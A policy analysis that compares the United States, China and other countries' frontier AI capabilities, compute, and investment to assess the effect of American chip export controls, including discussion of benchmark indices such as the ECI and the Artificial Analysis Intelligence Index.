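European and Japanese buyers were a small part of the market from the start. In the quarter that ended on 30 July 2023, Nvidia earned most of its $13.5 billion in revenue from the United States, China and Taiwan. All other countries, including those in Europe and the Gulf, Japan and South Korea, accounted for 13.9%, or less than $1.9 billion. These figures are only a rough guide to where the chips were used, because buyers may install them in another country.

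The controls probably freed few chips for other buyers in their first year. Each A800 that Nvidia sold to China used up an A100 that could have gone to Europe at full speed. The H20, which replaced the A800, was from the same generation as the H100 and competed for some of the same production. While these sales were legal, the controls reduced the quality of China's chips more than the number it took from the world's supply. The effect on other buyers should have been greatest when legal sales to China stopped, as they did for about three months in 2025.

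A rough calculation suggests how much this could distort a comparison. It starts from Epoch AI's shares of installed AI compute: 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else. Suppose that China's share would have been 25% without the controls, a figure invented for the example, and that the world total would have been the same. Suppose also that the compute a leading developer needs grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate that CSIS cites. A change in a country's compute can then be converted into time:

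*months gained or lost = 12 × ln(compute with the controls ÷ compute without them) ÷ ln(4.6)*

China's share falls from 25% to 10%, which sets it back 7.2 months. The size of the apparent setback depends on who received the other 15 percentage points and which country serves as the comparison.

| | Freed chips shared in proportion to existing purchases | All freed chips go to American buyers |
|---|---|---|
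| US gain | 1.4 months | 1.8 months |
| European gain | 1.4 months | none |
| China's apparent loss, measured against Europe | 8.6 months | 7.2 months |
| China's apparent loss, measured against the US | 8.6 months | 9.0 months |

In three of the four cases, the chips that China could not buy make the controls look more harmful than they were. The exception is the comparison with Europe if American buyers took all of those chips, because Europe then gained none. By Allen's account, the truth is near the right-hand column, so Europe is a better comparison than the United States on this point. The distortion is fairly small, at most a quarter of China's true loss. The figures are in months of growth in compute, which may not equal months of progress in capability, and the ratio depends on the guess about China's share.

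The right-hand column also implies that, if American buyers took all the freed chips, the controls themselves put Europe 1.8 months further behind the United States. Europe's lag is the main evidence that countries can fall behind without being denied chips, but a little of it may be a side effect of denying chips to China. This effect is too small to explain a gap of many months, but anyone attributing the gap to European weaknesses should subtract it first.

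American companies dominate the world's cloud market, so some of the chips they buy serve customers in Europe and Japan, which moves the result towards the left-hand column. On the other hand, the January 2026 rule shields only American customers from delays caused by H200 sales to China. If those sales resumed during a shortage, buyers elsewhere would face the delays, and looser controls on China could hurt European developers more than American ones. This has mattered little so far because few H200s have reached Chinese customers.

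### National models built on Chinese weights

Chinese laboratories also affect the comparison countries' results by publishing open-weight models. A developer can train one of these models further on its own data and release it under a new name, and the new model keeps most of the original's abilities.

Developers in the Gulf, South Korea and Japan have all built on Chinese models. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model. They report in their technical paper that they built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and that it matched or beat much larger models. They trained it further to reason through long problems and added techniques that use more computing power on each answer. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, also started from Qwen2.5 for its Korean-language model A.X 4.0. The Japanese company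 ELYZA built one of its reasoning models, ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B, on a Qwen model.

Such models raise the comparison countries' scores, which makes China's lead over them look smaller than its lead in training models from scratch. K2 Think's benchmark results are weak evidence of how well the UAE can develop AI with its own chips and engineers, because Alibaba paid for the most expensive part of the model's development.

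Chinese open-weight models can hide the effect of the controls completely. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model scores 80 with the controls and would have scored 95 without them. A Korean company downloads it and adds 3 points, so South Korea scores 83 with the controls and would have scored 98 without them. South Korea is 3 points ahead of China either way, so comparing the two countries shows no effect, even though the controls lowered both scores by 15 points. The more a country depends on Chinese weights, the more closely its results follow China's, and the more the comparison understates the harm.

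The controls may also have helped the comparison countries by encouraging Chinese laboratories to publish more of their work, for instance because the laboratories lacked the chips to serve large numbers of customers themselves. Developers in Seoul and Abu Dhabi would then have had better free models than they would have had without the controls. This would have raised their scores, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm to China. The study of software forks by Jin and colleagues is consistent with this but does not show that the controls caused laboratories to release more.

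A researcher can avoid much of the problem by counting only models that a country's developers trained from scratch. For the UAE, that would exclude K2 Think but include its successor, K2 Think V2, which is built on a base model that the university trained itself. Counting this way doesn't remove Chinese influence entirely, since any laboratory can use the training methods that DeepSeek published.

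### The June 2026 restriction on American models

Until mid-2026 the comparison countries could use almost any American model on public sale. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend non-Americans' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, days after their public release. Politicians across Europe protested. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

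The administration's reasons were unclear. According to AI Frontiers, officials could plausibly have wanted to stop the release for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. The order followed a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The order left European and Japanese companies free to buy chips and train models with them, but they lost the use of a finished product. That loss can still slow AI developers, who use the best available models to write code, generate training data and test ideas. The order also affected the comparison countries more than China, because Anthropic already did not offer its models in China. If the order slowed European developers, their later results would be lower for a reason unrelated to chips. China would then look better beside them, and the comparison would understate the harm done by the chip controls.

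The effect on Europe was probably small, at least at first. A week after the order, AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not significantly worse off for the time being. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable 5, remained available, and open-weight models were only months behind. It also expected the government to restore access before long, partly because the order applied to foreign nationals at American laboratories, who are crucial to developing new models. While it lasted, the order could therefore have slowed Anthropic too, narrowing the gap between the American frontier and everyone else.

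Delayed access had already been a problem for cybersecurity. The EU obtained Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after the company began sharing it with a small group of American organisations to strengthen their defences. Over time, such episodes could push European governments to spend more on their own models, which would raise Europe's results instead of lowering them. The simplest way to exclude the order's effects from a comparison is to use models released before 12 June 2026.

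## How far each country trails the United States

Analysts express a capability gap in points or in months. The gap in points is the best American model's score minus the score of another country's best model on the same day. The lag in months is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that country's best model does now. If American scores rise at a steady rate, one follows from the other:

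*lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the United States gains in a year*

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should mean a lag of about 7 months. But when Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and a lag of only 4 months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed, so this comparison comes close to measuring how far China trails, and it matters whether the lag is 4 months or 7.

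### How the ECI works

Models rarely take all the same tests, and a plain average would favour those that took the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, adapts a method from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three numbers together from the known results, then rescales them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

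Epoch's two example benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If one model is 4 points above that difficulty and another is 4 points below, the formula predicts that they will score 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI but 58% and 42% on WeirdML, so the same 8-point gap looks much larger on ARC-AGI.

Going from 140 to 150 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 150 to 160. The forum post *General capability* notes that the scale's spacing comes from the statistical model, as with IQ. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, since it only requires knowing which models are better and when they came out, but it has a different drawback.

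### Why 8 points came to 4 months

Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the older model is not statistically significantly better. Epoch calculates that the lag would be 6 months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher. So the definition explains two of the three missing months. Most of the third comes from the rate of progress, because 8 points in 6 months is 16 points a year, slightly faster than the long-run trend.

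Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6, about 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. It had passed GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old, but no American model scored clearly above GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Counted from the day before that release, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If it also counts as tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the lag is counted from 5 February 2026, when stronger American models appeared, and falls to two and a half months.

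Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 points. The gap in points jumped from 6 to nearly 8, while the lag grew by only three days. The gap in points changes as soon as an American model is released, whereas the lag in months grows slowly and then falls suddenly when the other country releases a good model.

The tie rule also favors models with uncertain scores. The wider a model's confidence interval, the harder it is to show that an older model is better, and Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The 6-month figure is therefore safer for comparing countries.

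Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This calculation uses another rule, which treats scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Epoch's data start in January 2023, three months after the first chip controls, so they lack the pre-control scores needed for a difference-in-differences estimate.

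China's gap looks smaller on other measures. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* found that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. But a percentage lead is a poor guide to how many months behind a country is. The US lead on the ECI is 8 points out of 159, or only 5%, yet American laboratories took about half a year to build it.

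### Why Mistral Large 4 has two scores

The ECI lacks recent scores for most of the comparison countries. One of the last leading European models with a score is Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025. Epoch AI scored it at 134.2, about 10 points below OpenAI's o3. American models had passed 134.2 in September 2024, so France was about eight months behind.

More recent comparisons usually rely on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine tests, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The mainly text-based tests are in English, so excellent Korean or Arabic does not raise a model's score.

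Some of the tests magnify small differences between models. In one, models answer questions about long professional documents. Each task has about 13 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. If errors were independent, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would pass about 51% of the tasks, and a model that meets each one 90% of the time would pass about 25%.

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests when models become too good at them, which changes every score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 in June 2026 with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis gave the same model 50 on version 4.3, where the best score was 53, although better models had come out by then.

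One of these changes affected the score of Mistral Large 4, the company's trillion-parameter model of October 2026. On 9 October, Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported a score of 38. That was the best for any model from outside the United States and China, but below open-weight models from four Chinese companies: Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a later page of results, lists the same model at 26, using version 5.0.1. The 38 almost certainly comes from version 4.3, because Raschka (2026), whose gallery of models includes scores from both versions, dates his last 4.3 figures to 24 October and added version 5.0 on 1 November.

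The table compares models that have scores on both versions. The older figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes from The Code, a newsletter that reposted the firm's announcement.

| Model | Country | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | United States | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 44 | 32 | −12 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 38 | 26 | −12 |
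| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | China | 36 | 23 | −13 |

Mistral's gap to GPT-6 Astra grew from 15 points to 31 between versions of the index, though neither model had changed. The Chinese models fell just as far, so the order stayed the same. Ranks on this index are therefore much more trustworthy than distances, and a gap calculated across two versions is worthless. Artificial Analysis seems to recognise the problem, as its trends page (*AI 트렌드* in the Korean edition) now plots countries over time on a separate "Progress Index", which uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI.

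### The countries on one date

On 30 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked 83 models and model settings on version 5.0. The table lists each country's highest-scoring model.

| Country | Best scored model | Score | Points behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | 0 |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 46 | 13 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 33 |
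| UAE | K2 Horizon | 18 | 41 |
| South Korea | None on this version | – | – |
| UK | None under British ownership | – | – |
| Japan | None | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | None | – | – |

China would still rank second without Moonshot, because models from seven other Chinese developers also scored above Mistral Large 4, by between 1 and 8 points. Mistral Large 4 did beat some well-known Chinese models, including the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

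The UAE's entry is slightly uncertain because the leaderboard doesn't list K2 Horizon's maker. The model's name suggests it came from the Abu Dhabi university that produced K2 Think.

South Korea's missing score is misleading because its models did well on an earlier version. In August 2026 the start-up Motif Technologies scored 47 with Motif 3 on what Edaily identifies as version 4.1.1. Money Today (2026) reports scores of 42 for Upstage, another start-up, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. According to Edaily, Artificial Analysis called South Korea a "clear third" behind the United States and China. Money Today compares Motif's 47 with 63 for Claude Opus 4.6. It probably meant a newer Claude, because the later Opus 4.8 had scored only 56 in June. A gap of about 16 points is still plausible.

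Motif's 47 and Mistral's 38 aren't directly comparable because they come from different versions of the index. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5 lost 10 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 lost about 13. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3 within three points of Fable 5, or at about 57, and on version 4.3 it scored 44. A similar loss would leave Motif 3 with 34 to 37, just below Mistral, which fits Downing's report that Mistral Large 4 was the best model outside the two leading countries. Version 5.0 lowered the scores of models in this range by another 12 to 14 points, which would put Motif 3 at roughly 20 to 25. This rough conversion places South Korea close to France and probably above the UAE. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also found Motif 3 comfortably ahead of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scores 12 on version 5.0.

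GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scored 55 on version 4.1, equivalent to 42 to 45 on version 4.3 by the same conversion. France's Mistral Large 4 still had only 38 in October, so France was at least five and a half months behind the United States, and probably much further. China's Kimi K3 had passed GPT-5.5 by mid-July, within three months of its release.

Japan is harder to place because none of the 83 ranked entries is recognisably Japanese. The leaderboard therefore doesn't support the 2026 reports of strong Japanese models, though a model without a score isn't necessarily weak, as Motif 3 shows. But Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third in August and Mistral the best of the rest in October, which it could hardly have done if it had tested a Japanese model that could compete with the best Korean or French ones.

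Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that the research firm Counterpoint ranked the UAE's Falcon H1 first and Saudi Arabia's national model, ALLaM, near the top, ahead of models from France, South Korea and Japan. But Counterpoint scored government ownership, whether the developer built the underlying model, local-language depth and how widely people use the model, none of which measures capability. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credits South Korea and the UAE with "top-tier models", but that phrase could cover both Motif 3 and a model that scores far below it.

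### Which country a model belongs to

Without Google DeepMind, the UK has no model worth listing. DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but it belongs to an American company. If Gemini 4 Carbon counted as British, the UK would have the best model in the world and lead the United States by one point, since the best remaining American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

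Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models lists DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the UK, but also states that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States. Epoch's 2026 data on open and closed models list DeepMind as American only. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* assigns models by where the developer is based, and merges France, the UK and Germany into a single "Europe". On the October leaderboard, those three countries together would be level with the frontier if DeepMind counted as British, and 33 points behind it otherwise.

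Whether DeepMind counts as British or American depends on the question. It is good evidence that people in London can build frontier models, and leaving it out would make British talent look much weaker than it is. For a control comparison, however, it belongs with the United States, because it relies on Google's money and data centres and so doesn't show what a British company could do by buying chips on the open market.

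Mergers could further blur which country a model belongs to. Axios describes a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which might one day produce a model that is both Canadian and German. The deal would change little for now, because Cohere's Command A+ scores 6.

### Models nobody can use, and models built for the test

Public rankings omit unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so published scores tend to understate the lead of closed models. If American companies began holding back more of their best models, China's measured gap would shrink even without Chinese progress.

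Claude Fable 5 is a borderline case because it topped Artificial Analysis's June ranking, with a score of 60, while the US government's order kept it off the market. Counting only available models would have lowered the American score to 56 and cut every other country's gap by four points that week.

Developers can also train their models to do well on familiar public tests. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Chinese and French scores fell between versions 4.3 and 5.0, which fits this explanation. The fall could also mean that those models are worse at the longer and harder tasks in the newer version.

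The gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. On *DAYJOB*, a coding test by the data company Surge AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% on 60 tasks that require an experienced engineer's judgement, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%. On the Intelligence Index they are only 8 points apart, at 54 and 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows a similar mismatch, with 50 on the index and 16.1% on *DAYJOB*, so Kimi's results are weak evidence that it was tuned to the index. Strong models can have very different weaknesses, and a single private test is a poor measure of a whole country.

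### Counting notable models

Some comparisons count models instead of scoring them. Stanford's *AI Index 2026* lists 50 notable American models from 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. South Korea came third with five.

The Korean figure shows how unreliable such counts are. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that the index is due to raise the country's total from five to eight. That is a 60% increase without a single new model, and half of the eight come from one company, LG. Counts favor countries with many developers that each release several models. They don't measure how good the best model is, which matters most for a frontier comparison, so a country with one frontier model would rank below a country with five mediocre ones.

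### The ranking

The United States is first and China second on every version of the index, and no plausible correction changes that order. How far China trails is less certain. In the first half of 2026 its lag was about 6 months if Chinese models must beat the older American ones, and about 4 if a statistical tie is enough. In July Kimi K3 briefly came much closer on version 4.1, where it seems to have passed every American model released before June, but its gap to Fable 5 doubled from 3 points to 6 on version 4.3. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than the "several months or more" that the China researcher Kyle Chan gave in testimony to a House committee.

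France and South Korea come next, too close to rank with confidence. France's Mistral Large 4 was probably slightly ahead in October, but South Korea led in August, and one release could reverse the order again. The UAE is probably fifth. Japan and Saudi Arabia most likely rank below France and South Korea, but without scores nobody can say how far below, or which of those two is ahead. The UK's place depends almost entirely on whether DeepMind counts as British. If it counts as American, the UK has no score either.

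## Capital and the chips it bought

European companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout the period of the controls, while Chinese companies could not. Yet China has at least as much AI compute as Europe, and probably about twice as much. Europe bought few chips despite being allowed to, so its developers' shortage had a different cause from China's. The most obvious candidate is a lack of money.

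### Where the compute ended up

Epoch AI bases its national shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022, on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that mounts a processor beside its memory, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026). Trade records can therefore indicate where the chips go from there. Epoch adds the chips that China makes for itself, since these may never cross a border.

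China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The American share of computing power is still rising, and reached 78% of the amount added in the first half of 2026.

Customs data miss many chips because chips often travel inside servers and other equipment, and customs officers record the equipment instead. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that, for chips of all kinds, American production and recorded imports together account for only half of what the United States uses. Smuggling also distorts the data. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Anyone who relied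 on the Malaysian records would miss about $3 billion of hardware that went to China.

Estimates for the comparison countries are much rougher than those for the United States and China. The table combines Epoch's customs estimate with estimates from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI.

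| Estimate | United States | China | Europe | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: compute added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the remaining 18% |
| MUFG: frontier compute, 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | Under 5% (EU) | 5% |
| Europe 2031: current share, by electrical power | – | 11% | About 5% | – |

These three measurements are not independent. MUFG credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, and Europe 2031 takes its Chinese figure from Epoch. MUFG's figures for the two leaders match an older Epoch dataset of known computing clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems.

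The 5% figure for Europe's share may be too high. Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent will have around 2 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would make Europe's share about 3% by then.

China's share could also be lower. Europe 2031 puts it at about 5% when measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. That would leave China level with Europe. But the Epoch data behind this figure exclude smuggled chips, and if those make up a third of China's compute, its share rises to about 7.5%.

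No source gives separate shares for Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. If Europe has 5%, Epoch's estimate leaves 13% for them and the rest of the world, including Malaysia and India, which host many data centres, while MUFG's estimate leaves 5%. On either estimate, each of these countries almost certainly has far less compute than China.

Japan, Germany and France were once leaders in supercomputing. Epoch AI describes their role in AI clusters by May 2025 as marginal, and attributes the change largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American. Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of the most powerful machines. Countries with good public supercomputers but no technology giant lost ground when private companies began to outspend governments.

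Twice the compute isn't an enormous advantage for China. At the growth rate used earlier, 4.6-fold a year, compute doubles in about five and a half months. Five and a half months could be a large part of China's lead over France, though the estimate applies directly only if the leading developer in each place has the same share of its region's compute.

Data centres vary too much in size for their number to be a good measure of a country's computing capacity. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Quartz reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, around 525 each in Germany and the UK, and 449 in China, so a ranking by number would put China behind both European countries.

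### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A chip in Frankfurt does not necessarily help a German developer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities in a country from those of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold only one position, but four are located in Vietnam.

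A country's share of compute also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Google plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. Chips imported for those data centres will appear as German in customs records and as American in a survey of owners. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share located in the United States is similar, at 72%, but this is a coincidence, since the five own chips abroad and other companies own many of the chips in America.

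Most leading AI developers own few chips and rent what they need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so the chips Anthropic uses to train its models are listed under Amazon or Google. A European developer can rent chips from the same companies, in Europe or in Virginia. It can therefore use more compute than its own country has, though its budget will often limit how much.

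The compute that each country's developers use is the most important measure for comparing countries to judge the export controls, but it is also the hardest to observe. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database by the developer's country. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. Europe's developers therefore account for an even smaller share of frontier training than Europe's 3% to 5% of the world's compute would suggest, presumably because many chips in Europe run American companies' services. Figures for chips inside China understate the compute available to Chinese companies because they omit the chips those companies rent abroad.

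### How much money there was

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts private investment, such as venture capital, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Country | 2025 | Total, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 |
| China | 12.4 | 131.8 |
| UK | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 17.2 |
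| Saudi Arabia | 2.0 | under 4.2 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| UAE | under 1.0 | 4.2 |

Europe received $20.9 billion in 2025, about half of what OpenAI raised in a single round that March. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in its first round, more than all the AI companies in Japan or all those in South Korea raised that year. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September, the largest round for a European model developer, led by ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines.

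The narrower category of generative AI is more relevant to frontier models. American companies raised $163.6 billion in 2025 and European ones $3.2 billion, a ratio of 51 to 1. The ratio of compute is much smaller, about 14 to 1 if the United States has 72% and Europe 5%.

The difference is partly because worldwide investment in generative AI more than tripled in 2025, while the compute shares reflect purchases since 2022. The compute in Europe also includes chips that American companies bought and installed there. European developers' funding disadvantage is therefore probably worse than the 14 to 1 ratio implies, but it may not be as bad as 51 to 1, since a few very large deals dominate the American total.

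European totals also depend on a few deals. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from one pairing of investor and country. Among the EU's 27 members, the share was only 28%, with no recovery above the 2021 level.

The money can be converted into chips at the rental price of two dollars per chip-hour that CSIS used for DeepSeek's H800s:

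*chips rented for a year = investment ÷ (2 × 8,760 hours)*

If every generative AI company in Europe pooled its money and spent nothing on staff, the combined $3.2 billion would rent about 183,000 chips for a year, slightly fewer than the largest single cluster had in early 2025. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, around half of it on research and development, and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion.

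The largest American technology companies have far more to spend than any start-up. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses. But most of these companies rent computing power to AI laboratories or run their own, and no company in the comparison countries spends nearly as much.

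The EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that European developers could use. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, put their total cost at about €30 billion (around $35 billion), or two months of Amazon's capital spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past growth continues, the leading machine in 2030 will alone need $200 billion of hardware.

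The gigafactories could still matter a great deal to a company of Mistral's size, especially if a few developers got most of the capacity, but they are unlikely to change Europe's position in the world. Europe 2031 expects the continent's AI computing capacity to grow about tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2031, if companies and governments build most of the projects they have announced. Its share of the world total would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5%, because everyone else is building too. More money wouldn't help immediately either, because chip production is near its limit and a European buyer with a larger budget would mostly be taking chips from American customers.

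### Why China's figures do not fit

China raised only $1.5 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2025, less than half of Europe's total. If private investment determined how much compute a country had, China would have less than Europe. The United States leads China by 111 to 1 in such investment but only about 7 to 1 in compute.

This is largely because the data exclude what established companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can buy chips with profits from their other businesses, and Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among the ways Chinese companies make money from AI indirectly. Europe has few companies that could do this, whereas CSIS noted that Chinese companies nearly matched American spending on data centres before the controls.

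The Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which seek both profit and progress towards the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 China announced a new $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The US federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

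Adding the $184 billion of state money to China's private total since 2013 gives about $316 billion, which reduces the American lead from nearly 6 to 1 to 2.4 to 1. The sum is crude, since the periods differ and some of the state money may have gone to companies with no connection to frontier models. But even a large error would leave China far ahead of every comparison country, including the best funded, the UK, which has raised $34 billion since 2013.

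China had more money behind its AI sector than Europe did before the chip controls began, and it still has more. Its lead over Europe is what one would expect from that advantage, whether the controls are strong or weak.

### What the Gulf's money has bought

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are a possible test of what money can do without many engineers or a large home market. Investment data for private companies are a poor guide to their budgets, because most of the money belongs to the state.

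Abu Dhabi showed early that money could buy a competitive model. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre there, released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time. The institute had trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The later Emirati K2 models still trail the best French and Chinese ones.

Saudi Arabia concentrated its effort in Humain, a state-backed company that announced a $5 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon's cloud business in May 2025. The country's private AI investment that year exceeded Japan's and South Korea's. No Saudi model has yet scored near the frontier, although Humain is young.

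Much of the Gulf's money goes abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is one of the four partners in the American Stargate project, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, the UAE's chip licences are conditional on a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent at home. DIGITIMES reports that in September 2026 the UAE also announced €40 billion of investment in Germany, shared among AI, energy and defence. These investments add little to the computing power of Emirati developers.

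The Gulf states have announced very large projects at home. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, compared with the 2 gigawatts it expects in all of Europe at the end of 2026. Little of the Gulf capacity exists so far, and even the first phase of Stargate UAE had yet to open in late October.

In November 2025, Washington allowed G42 and Humain each to buy 35,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 of the largest AI data centres have the compute of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Each company's allowance was therefore around 0.2% of the total, enough to train a good model but not to compete with the companies at the frontier.

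Cheap energy is a smaller advantage than it seems. Lokshin (2026) models 85 countries in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* and finds that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12% to 20%, because most of it is hardware, which costs about the same everywhere. Small differences in regulation, financing or trust can cancel the savings from cheap power. Lokshin is mainly concerned with developing countries, which lack finance, unlike the Gulf states. But the model also includes political alignment with buyers, and the long negotiations over chips suggest that alignment was the Gulf's main difficulty.

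The 2026 war with Iran made the Gulf riskier. In April, Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail global compute growth, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. That disruption could affect American developers, who have taken a good deal of Gulf money. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to hurt a rival may increasingly target data centres. It is too early to tell how much the war has set back the Gulf's AI programmes.

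US licensing limited Gulf developers' chip purchases for more than two years, and they are still waiting for the biggest cluster. The evidence so far supports the view that licensing can slow a well-funded buyer. It doesn't yet show whether a rich country can buy large numbers of chips and still fail to produce frontier models, as a critic of the controls might argue.

Even when Stargate UAE is running, the useful figure will be how much compute Emirati and Saudi teams get to train their own models, because American companies will probably use much of the rest.

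### Whether capital is a cause or a result

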